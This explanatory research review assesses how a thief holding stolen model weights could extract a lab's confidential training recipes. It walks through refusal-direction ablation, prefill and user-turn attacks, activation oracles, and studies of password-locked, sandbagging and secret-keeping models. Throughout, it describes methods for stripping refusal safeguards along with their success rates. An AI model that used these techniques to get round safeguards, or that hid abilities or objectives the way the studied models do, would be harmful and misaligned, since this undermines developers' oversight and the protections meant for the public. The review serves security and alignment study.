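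The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well. Removing directions left refusal rates of 4% to 34% in the older model and 42% to 68% in the newer one, while ARA left 13% in the older model and 11% in the newer one. In the larger Qwen pair, the refusal rate left after ARA rose more from the older model to the newer one than the rate left after direction-based methods. In the Mistral pair, the newer model was no more than a few points harder to edit than the older one by any method. Across all five pairs, the remaining refusal rate changed from the older model to the newer one by −1 to +37 points after removing directions and by −26 to +34 points after ARA.

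To judge the risk from a thief, I would look mainly at the last column, because a thief can try every method and keep whichever works. Before editing, these newer models refused 74% to 90% of the prompts. Even the low figures in that column overstate the protection, because Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. One public edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, and both had average scores on ability tests within a point of the originals.

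The differences between generations are less reliable than they look in the table, because Young ran each method only once on each of the eight larger models. On the smallest pair, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and ARA's 14-point difference between the old and new models disappeared. Young used this spread to estimate how much the other results might vary. Of the differences between releases, only the OLMo increase after removing directions was larger than expected by chance under both assumptions Young tried.

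The choice of prompts also matters. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code. After directions were removed, the newer Gemma refused 49 points more than the older one on these prompts, but 7 points less on the public collections.

Nobody has checked the judge, WildGuard, against human readers on edited models, whose responses may be odd in ways its training did not cover. A count of stock phrases in the opening of each response matched WildGuard on average, but differed from it by 7 points for a typical edited model. Some non-refusals also lacked what the prompt asked for. A second classifier found harmful content in only about three-quarters of the responses from the larger edited models that WildGuard had classified as non-refusals.

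Some apparent resistance came from a mismatch between the edit and the architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number after a matrix has produced it, which can undo part of the edit. If the model doubles the second entry of $(3.2, -2.4)$, the result is $(3.2, -4.8)$, which again has a component along $r$. When Young corrected the refined method for this rescaling, refusals fell by another 20 points in Gemma-4-31B, though with serious damage to the model, and by 7.5 points in Olmo-3.1-32B. The first edit might also fail on the laboratory's internal model if its architecture is unusual, but a holder has the file and can work out why.

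### How common these edits have become

Press reports from 2026 describe the method as quick and popular. The Financial Times used the tool Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had edited Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and the number of downloads is not the number of users.

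WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, up from about 600 in 2024. It quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that making one used to require a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop.

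The public tools might not work on a stolen model, because they are built for architectures that developers have published. They don't cover all of those either, and one toolkit that Young considered did not support Qwen3.5-4B. A laboratory's largest model would also need far more computing power than a laptop has. Neither obstacle would delay a capable group for long, since the calculation only involves taking averages and subtracting one from another.

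### Refusing to harm and refusing to disclose

The results above all concern refusals of harmful or borderline requests. Asking which data a team dropped isn't harmful, so whether the same edit would get the laboratory's model to answer depends on what triggers its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a narrow internal signal of harm. As the experiment copied more of the model's moral representation from one request to another, the model's moral judgement kept changing, but its tendency to refuse changed no more than when only the harm signal was copied. This varies by model family, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal drew on moral content more broadly. A question about web-forum text would barely activate either the harm signal or the broader moral representation.

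Non-disclosure training would therefore have to rely on another cue, such as the project's name. If that cue triggers refusal through the same mechanism as harmful requests do, one edit would remove both kinds of refusal. Otherwise, an edit aimed at harmful requests would leave the refusal to disclose secrets in place.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studied the closest thing to confidentiality in an ordinary chat model, its tendency to avoid answering questions about its own instructions. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the direction that separated these questions from neutral ones was about 75 degrees from the direction that separated harmful requests from neutral questions. It had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with a refusal direction computed using Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing that refusal direction would therefore leave the direction for questions about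 instructions with $\sqrt{1 - 0.24^2}$, or about 97%, of its length.

Angles alone don't prove that two mechanisms work independently, so the researchers also tested what happened when they switched off parts of the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of more specific features. They switched off the 250 features most closely tied to harmful requests and, separately, the 250 most closely tied to questions about the model's instructions. Without the harm features, the model refused 55% of harmful requests instead of 100%, but it still refused every question about its instructions. Without the instruction features, it refused 35% of the questions about its instructions and 95% of the harmful requests. Making the same harm edit at a later layer affected both kinds of refusal, which suggests that the two mechanisms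 meet before the model produces its answer.

There is also some evidence that different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Joad and colleagues, who extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refusal and found that steering a model along any of them produced refusal about equally well. But this doesn't show that a thief could disable refusal by removing one direction, because several directions could each trigger refusal and the others would still work.

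I think a standard abliterated copy of the laboratory's model could well go on declining questions about recipes. But a holder who noticed this could compute a new direction from those questions, since the method doesn't need their answers. It is much less clear what the model would then reveal. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the features tied to questions about instructions, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% of responses, but deflections replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of responses were neither, which is one or two responses, since each test used 10 to 20 prompts. Gemma, the model they tested, may also have had little to reveal. Young lists the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as having no system role, the part of a chat template that normally holds such instructions.

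Subtracting a direction built from recipe questions might also weaken the model's knowledge of the recipes, which is what the holder wants. If the holder compares those questions with ones about cooking and travel, the difference between the averages will contain the subject of the recipes as well as the refusal to discuss it.

Comparing the refused questions with questions about published training recipes, which the model answers freely, should cancel out most of the effect of subject matter. Results with matched questions are mixed, however. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tried both matched and unmatched comparisons on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Directions from unmatched questions eliminated all ten refusals in the test, while directions from questions on the same topics never removed more than one.

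Petrov attributes this to the difference between matched questions being about a tenth as large. But the usual formula scales $r$ to length 1, so its size shouldn't matter unless Petrov's software left that step out. Winninger also used harmless questions that matched the harmful ones in topic and sentence structure, and removing a single direction raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 1% to 77%. Matching can evidently work, at least when the subject is harm and the training set has 500 pairs.

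The method also requires sorting questions into those the model refuses and those it answers. If the laboratory had trained its model to deny knowing about the recipes, the holder would have to guess which denials were false before computing the difference between the two groups.

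## Why can the first words of an answer decide whether a model refuses?

In prefilling, the holder writes the first few words in the part of the text reserved for the model's response, and the model continues from there. Unlike fine-tuning and ablation, prefilling doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't risk damaging the facts the holder is after.

### One token at a time

A model writes one token at a time. A program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the model then reads the lengthened text and predicts the next one. This procedure is the same whether the earlier tokens came from the model or from a person. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product:

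$$p_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid q) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid q) \times p_\theta(y_2 \mid q, y_1) \times \cdots \times p_\theta(y_m \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

Non-disclosure training has to make this product small for any answer that reveals the secret. Making the first factor small is enough, even if all the others stay close to 1. But a holder who supplies the first few tokens removes those tokens' factors from the product, leaving only the later ones.

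In an example with invented numbers, the laboratory's model is asked which data the team dropped. It opens with a refusal 98% of the time and then reveals nothing. The other 2% of the time it begins to answer, and 90% of those answers name the forum text. The chance of disclosure is therefore 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. If the holder of the weights supplies the start of an answer, the chance rises to 90%.

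The holder, who faces no rate limit, could also keep asking the same question, which can get a different response each time because the program picks tokens at random. If each response has a 1.8% chance of disclosing the secret, the chance of at least one disclosure in 200 responses is $1 - 0.982^{200}$, or about 97%. Repeated responses to one phrasing are independent because each starts from the same probabilities, whereas different phrasings tend to fail together.

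On average, those 200 responses would contain three or four disclosures. They would be easy to find if the rest were open refusals. If the laboratory had trained the model to give false answers instead, the holder would have to pick the disclosures out from nearly 200 false accounts of the dropped data.

### Refusal training that mostly changes the opening

Real models from a few years ago resembled the invented one, in a less extreme form. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models they were built from. It took 330 harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers and measured how far the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer, using KL divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.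 The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its continuation much as the pretrained models did.

The refusals also tended to begin the same way. The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases for 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma model used a single phrase for 96.7%. Such an opening greatly reduces harmful responses even without refusal training. When Qi and colleagues put a stock refusal at the start of the pretrained models' responses, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A model learns in pretraining that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so refusal training only has to make the apology likely.

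Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few words of an answer. People who write example responses don't start with dangerous instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are hardly any half-finished harmful answers left to penalise. The laboratory's pairs of recipe questions and polite refusals would also lack examples of refusing partway through an answer.

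This shallowness may also help explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the loss gradients were largest at the first few tokens.

To fix this, they trained the model on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They wrote 256 such examples for the Llama model. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary questions with the model's own earlier answers to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful response after they supplied the start of one.

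| Tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also helped against repeated sampling. Drawing responses under varied randomness settings produced harmful ones for 54.9% of the requests before the training and 11.3% after it.

### Prefilling on current models

Supplying the opening words of an answer still gets most open-weight models to help with harmful requests. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six developers on 179 such requests. They prepared 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the response as substantial help. For comparison,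 they also gave the models each request 115 times without an opening.

Five tries at the single most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Instruct. If a request counts as a success when any of the 115 attempts worked, the attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models. It was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

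The results support the sampling example, at least for some models. Without a supplied opening, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response at least once for 83% of requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more consistently, so for them supplying an opening increased harmful responses far more than repeated attempts did.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested how the length of a harmful opening affects refusals. They trained a model to give harmful answers, used the first part of those answers to start other models' responses, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. With 25 supplied tokens, refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

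The holder of the laboratory's model could not copy these experiments exactly. Zhang and colleagues took their openings from real answers, and 100 tokens of a real answer contain some of its facts. The holder does not have the real answer, so their opening has to stop before the fact they want, which may make it less effective. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, averaged over six models, a generic agreement to help worked on about 20% of requests, while the best kind of opening worked on 74%.

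Guessing at the dropped data could be worse than leaving the gap. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* that reasoning models give more wrong answers in mathematics when they start from flawed working. If a holder guesses wrongly, the model may repeat the guess with a convincing explanation.

Prefilling, which leaves the weights alone, does not always give better answers than abliteration, which edits them. Struppek and colleagues had another model compare answers from prefilled and abliterated models. It rated the prefilled answers better in 87% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated ones better in 86% and 92% of pairs for the two Qwen3-Next models. They did not check whether the answers were factually correct.

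### Why the assistant's role matters

In non-disclosure training, the model reads a question, then the template marker that opens the assistant's turn, and then the refusal. The training directly adjusts only the probabilities of text that comes after that marker. It does not directly adjust what the model would write in the user's turn or in plain text with no template, and someone who holds the weights can prompt the model in either way. Without a template, the model goes back to continuing a document, as it did when it learned the experiment notes.

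In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a hypothesis from Marks and colleagues that secrecy is mainly a trait of the assistant persona and may not apply when the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Having the model write as the user worked well for eliciting secrets from two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model, as did ordinary prefilling.

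Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of why the marker matters. They trained a probe to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. It was more than 99.5% accurate when it used the activations at an assistant marker inserted partway through the answer, and clearly less accurate when it used those at the latest word. Inserting the marker in the middle of a harmful answer also made many models stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 did so over 95% of the time, even after 500 supplied tokens. But someone holding stolen weights would not insert the marker mid-answer.

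Chat training makes other behaviour depend on the role too. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read the same responses in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no template. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. Entropy was lowest in the assistant's turn, and lower still when the model had written the response itself. The pretrained version's entropy depended only modestly on format and not at all on who wrote the response.

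But the dependence on role may weaken with further training. Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3-32B at different stages of its chat training. After the first stage, in which the model imitates example responses, it had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, but only in the assistant's turn. The next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, extended the effect to the other two formats. If secrecy changes in the same way, which it may not, a laboratory that relied on imitation alone would leave its secrets least protected outside the assistant's turn.

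### When a supplied opening fails

Models that reason before they answer have more opportunity to return to a refusal after an attacker supplies their first words. When Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, they succeeded on only 25% of requests, even counting all 115 attempts. The model usually wrote that the request was not allowed and then refused. But when they bypassed the reasoning, they succeeded on at least 99% of requests.

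Bypassing refusal this way made the model worse at reasoning. Its score on a mathematics test, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points with almost every kind of opening. That might matter little to someone with the weights who wants a single fact, but more to someone who wants the model to plan a training run. An opening tailored to the model avoided most of this loss. It succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by about 5 points.

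Several other reasoning models wrote out the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The refusal would still offer some protection on a service that hides the reasoning, but someone who has the weights can read everything the model writes.

Starting from unsafe reasoning can also make a model's answers less safe. Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from them. The four models' safety scores fell by 36% on average. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, to recover from such openings. On a test with prefilled openings, this training raised safety scores by 24% over other training methods. The models also stayed safe when the researchers repeatedly overrode their reasoning.

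Training a model to recover works less well as the supplied text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of requests after 500 supplied tokens, while the original refused almost none. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does, and makes models more resistant to prefilling. Recovery training might hold up better for secrets than for dangerous requests, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't write 500 tokens of it.

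Some of the strongest models notice or resist text that someone else has written as if it were theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never flagged its own text. When the researchers altered its reasoning, it moved back towards its usual choice 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the inserted text as someone else's.

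The model resisted mainly because the supplied text conflicted with its usual preference. An odd writing style mattered more for whether the model flagged the text. If the same holds for secrets, a model firmly trained to deny something might return to its denial after a few words of confession. But a preference about games is very different from a trade secret, and someone with the stolen weights can keep trying different openings.

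Prefilling also works poorly when training has suppressed the words of the secret themselves. In the invented example, the model named the forum text 90% of the time once it had begun to answer. If non-disclosure training had cut this to 1%, supplying the opening would raise the chance of disclosure only from 0.02% to 1%. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked much less well than on their other models. It worked better when the model could express the secret in another form.

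A laboratory could protect a code name this way. Protecting "forum text" would be harder, because the laboratory's own researchers need the model to write about forum text whenever they plan a run.

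## What happened when researchers trained models to keep a secret?

The closest laboratory evidence on confidentiality comes from models that researchers trained to use a fact but deny having it. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of these models, each from an open-weight chat model, and compared about ten ways of extracting the secret.

### A word, an instruction and a gender

The hidden-word model plays the guessing game Taboo. It gives hints about one word, such as "gold", but never says it. Researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses, plus 150 examples in which the assistant refuses to reveal the word when asked. The word appears nowhere in the data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to write.

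The encoded-instruction model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as an unreadable string of characters. The instruction might be to reply in Polish or to use only capital letters. Researchers used about 43,000 examples to train the model to obey such instructions, and 5,000 more to train it never to reveal their contents.

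Researchers trained the gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, on 500 questions with answers that all suited a woman (or, in a separate version, a man). For example, the answer to a question about iron intake gave the amount recommended for women. Another 225 examples contained direct questions about gender, and in most of them the assistant replied that it could not determine the user's gender.

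All three kinds of model learned their secrets through low-rank adapters. Cywiński and colleagues also mixed the training data for the secrets with ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft, they left out the chat for the two Gemma models, and the narrow training biased the models' activations so strongly towards the secret that it was unrealistically easy to read from them. They also confirmed that each model could use its secret. On tasks that depended on it, the trained models scored about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

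### How well each method worked

In each test, a smaller model acted as the attacker and tried to guess the secret. Gemma 3 4B had one guess at the word or the gender. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers picked because it cannot decode Base64, had five guesses at the encoded instruction. The researchers gave the attacker a question, the secret-keeping model's response, the output of one elicitation method and the kind of secret to look for.

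Some of those methods read activations from a middle layer. A model normally turns its final activation into probabilities for the next token by multiplying it by an output matrix $U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the activation $h$ from a middle layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(U h)$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The most probable words in $p$ can include a word that later layers suppress. A simpler variant skips the matrix and finds the words whose vectors are closest in direction to $h$.

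Other methods used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation into features. Many features are active on almost any text, so the researchers multiplied each feature's average activation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is how often the feature is active in general. This factor is about 0.7 for a feature active on half of all tokens and about 9.2 for one active on a single token in 10,000. The guesser received either written descriptions of the highest-scoring features or the words closest to them.

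The table shows the results for direct requests for the secret. The word and gender columns give the percentage of guesses that were correct, and random guessing would score 50% on gender. The instruction column gives a GPT-4 model's score for how similar in meaning the best of five guesses was to the real instruction.

| What the guesser received besides the original response | Hidden word | Encoded instruction (score out of 100) | User's gender |
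|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Words from the logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Words closest to the activation | 2.8% | 52.2 | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Words closest to those features | 2.9% | 42.5 | 60.7% |
| A response written with noise added to the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| A response sampled with more randomness | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
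| A response after a long list of examples | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| A response continued from a supplied opening | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| A supplied opening and noise together | 4.7% | 92.3 | 95.1% |
| Text that the model wrote as the user | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

Prefilling and its variant, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, almost always exposed the gender and the encoded instruction. Reading activations helped less, and the best method for reading them depended on the secret. Adding noise was meant to disrupt what the model had learned about concealment, but it mostly made the text less coherent. The long list of examples, which showed an assistant revealing one secret after another, failed, possibly because it filled only about 8,000 tokens, the most Gemma 2 9B can read at once. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that more or different examples could work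 better.

The success of prefilling depended heavily on the wording of the opening. In preliminary tests on the gender model, ten similar openings succeeded between 45% and 88% of the time, and the researchers kept the best one. Someone who did not know the right answers could not have identified it. The encoded-instruction model was less sensitive to wording, and all ten openings tried on it scored at least 98.

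### Why the hidden word resisted

When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, the hidden-word model rarely refused to continue, but it usually named a wrong word, sometimes the word "secret". The researchers think this happened because training had suppressed the English token for the real word.

The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes gave the word in another language, whose tokens the training had not suppressed. Asking for a translation did not work alone, because the model still refused. In tests covering 20 languages, success rose dramatically when they asked for a translation and also supplied the start of the model's answer. The word had two separate protections, a refusal and a suppressed token, so an attack that overcame only one appeared to fail.

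Another reason the activation methods failed on the secret word is that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without working out what it is, which leaves little to read in the middle layers. When asked for an ordinary hint, the model had to draw on the word to answer. The guesser then identified the word 42% of the time from the hint alone, and about 85% of the time when it also had words read from the activations. Words read the same way from the original Gemma model lowered its accuracy to between 9% and 30%, so the improvement came from the secret.

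This suggests that whoever holds the laboratory's model should first ask it to plan a training run and read its activations while it works, then ask it directly which data the team dropped.

### Better tools for reading activations

Two later studies improved on these readings. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. They used about a million training examples, none from a model with a secret. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-weight model and 90 for a 70-billion-weight one, which someone with stolen weights could afford even on a modest budget.

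On Cywiński and colleagues' models, the oracle found the hidden word 21% of the time after a direct demand for it, compared with 4% for the best earlier reading method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59, compared with 52, but prefilling still worked far better.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test with material closer to a laboratory's notes. They trained models on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 imaginary people, covering facts such as a favourite food or board game. They then gave the model only a name and used the oracle to read the facts from its activations. The oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, was right 35% of the time. When asked open-ended questions about the same facts, the open-weight models answered more than 80% correctly, since nobody had trained them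 to withhold anything. Activations at a person's name evidently don't reveal everything the model could say about that person, so someone holding the weights would learn much more by getting the model to talk than by reading its activations.

An oracle also gives wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, because its training never taught it to express uncertainty.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva used five different words to compare Qwen3-8B models that hide a word but give hints with versions trained to refuse more strictly. When the hinting models gave a hint, an oracle named the exact word 93% of the time. The strict models were harder to read, so strict refusal may offer some protection against oracles as well as against questions. However, even when the oracle did not name the correct word, that word still ranked above chance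 in its predictions.

Training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's own activations made it worse at reading that model, although the researchers had expected it to become better. For one set of hinting models, oracles trained on the original Qwen model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still present in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle had learned not to output it.

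This could hinder someone who has stolen a model. The best oracles in both studies learned from a version of the model that had never seen the secret. A thief who copied only the finished internal model would have to train an oracle on activations that carry the secrets. The effect may be weaker for a model with thousands of confidential facts than for one in which a single word is always present, but nobody has tested that.

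### Abilities behind a password

The idea of planting something in a model and then trying to recover it is older than these experiments. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid abilities rather than facts. For each problem $x$, they trained a model to give a strong model's answer if the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answer if it did not. The training lowered

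$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{weak}} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{strong}} \mid \text{password}, x).$$

The model looked poor to anyone without the password. The researchers locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU exam questions. In most cases, the weak model had only 1 billion weights.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. Very few good demonstrations, such as correct solutions from GPT-4, were needed to restore most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, one was often enough. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

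Training a locked model on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics usually restored its performance in the other areas too. This often happened even when each area had its own password, though on MMLU the result varied by subject, and the models with several passwords were less firmly locked to begin with.

Results were less reliable when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from an older 7-billion-weight Llama model did better than that model but often stayed well below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. The researchers also tried training without demonstrations, using only a way of checking answers. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, a program picked the best 64, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding faults. It did worse in mathematics,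 where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct solution for training to reinforce.

A thief who stole the laboratory's weights would be even worse off, with no correct answers to show the model and no program to check its answers. The thief could perhaps test a recipe by training a small model with it, at some expense, but this would show only whether the recipe works, not whether the laboratory used it.

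The thief might already know some of the laboratory's secrets, for instance from a former employee. Greenblatt and colleagues' results on separate passwords suggest that training the model on those secrets could bring out others. But a later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for caution. One team built five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which hid abilities on some tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did.

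A single correct demonstration from the same test restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability. Demonstrations from tests on which the models were hiding nothing did not restore it, and neither did training against refusals. The two studies are compatible if training on one locked area also unlocks others, but training on areas that were never locked does not. In that case, training the stolen model on known confidential facts might reveal others, while training it on general honesty or public knowledge would reveal fewer.

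The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' game also struggled to tell concealment from ignorance. After up to 160 hours of work, without training the models, they had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one model that was hiding abilities and wrongly accused the three that were not. The hiding models had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. A laboratory could train a model to deny knowledge in much the same way, by having it copy the answers of a model that never saw the laboratory's notes.

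### Hidden objectives and behaviours

A hidden objective is somewhere between a fact and an ability. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then set up a game in which players who hadn't been told the objective tried to discover it. Their study introduced having the model write as the user, and also used plain text without the chat template.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested both techniques on a much larger set of models. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Many of the models confessed at first when asked, so the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions, rewrote those responses to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated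 each of the 56 and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers told it that each had one, but not what sort.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. Letting it supply openings, sample the user's turn or drop the template made no difference on its own. When another model wrote a varied batch of prompts for each technique, success rose to 51.6% for openings, 53.2% for the user's turn and 58.0% for text without a template.

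How a model learned the behaviour mattered even more. Some models had learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Batches of text without a template revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. The gains were modest for the models trained on conversations, and largely vanished after a stronger form of training against confession, which used the confessions as examples to avoid as well as the rewritten responses as examples to copy.

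The laboratory's model learned its recipes from documents, which puts it closer to the easier group. The analogy is imperfect because an investigator can find a behaviour such as flattery in ordinary responses, without the model admitting to it, whereas a fact about dropped data appears only if a task requires it.

### Can anyone tell that a model is hiding something?

Someone holding stolen weights would want to know whether the model's denials are true. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect from a model's writing whether it was concealing knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars. The models wrote short stories unrelated to the topic. The classifiers did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B and on three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

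That failure concerns models instructed in their prompts to conceal something. A thief supplies the prompt, so this concealment would not survive the theft. When the researchers trained the concealment into the weights, as a laboratory would, classifiers detected it more than 95% of the time, even when trained on other models that hid other topics. In a separate test, they detected it reliably in Qwen3 models of all six sizes, up to 32 billion weights. The study therefore does not show that large models can keep trained-in secrets without leaving a trace.

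These results also don't establish that such training can always be detected. The trained models wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories, with an average of 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for models prompted to conceal. The classifiers may have been detecting this damage, which a laboratory with a bigger budget would try to avoid. Ten computer science students judged the same kind of stories by eye. They were right 70% of the time about trained-in concealment and 64% of the time about prompted concealment, but they often disagreed about particular stories.

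Even with a perfect detector, a thief would learn only that the model is hiding something, which someone who has stolen an internal research model probably assumes already.

### How far the results carry over to a laboratory

The planted secrets are tiny. A gender is one of two possibilities, and the encoded instruction is a short phrase. The instruction also appears in the prompt, so recovering it shows that the model will translate text it is given, but is little evidence of whether facts stored in its weights can be recovered. The original Llama model could already decode some Base64. A training recipe has many more parts. If a method recovered each of 20 independent details 95% of the time, it would get all 20 right in $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of attempts. A recipe with one mistake may still be very useful, but the thief would not know where the mistake was.

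Knowing that the secret was a gender also helped the guessers a lot, because they only had to choose between two answers. Without this hint, they might have missed the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had no such hint, and its lower success rates are probably a better guide to an open-ended search. But a thief who wants training recipes would have a fair idea of which questions to ask, though not of the range of possible answers.

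Other features of the experiments make secrets look safer than they would be. Each guesser was a small model that saw a single exchange. Cywiński and colleagues say that a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation, which makes it hard to tell whether the special methods were needed. They also did not test some promising techniques, such as steering a model's activations towards truthfulness.

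The hardest limit to assess is the training method. Each secret came from one round of supervised fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues note that secrets acquired over several stages, including further pretraining and reinforcement learning, might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract. This applies to the laboratory's recipes, which the model learned over a long period from code and notes. Greenblatt and colleagues found something similar in tiny models. Those locked from the start of training did unlock, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

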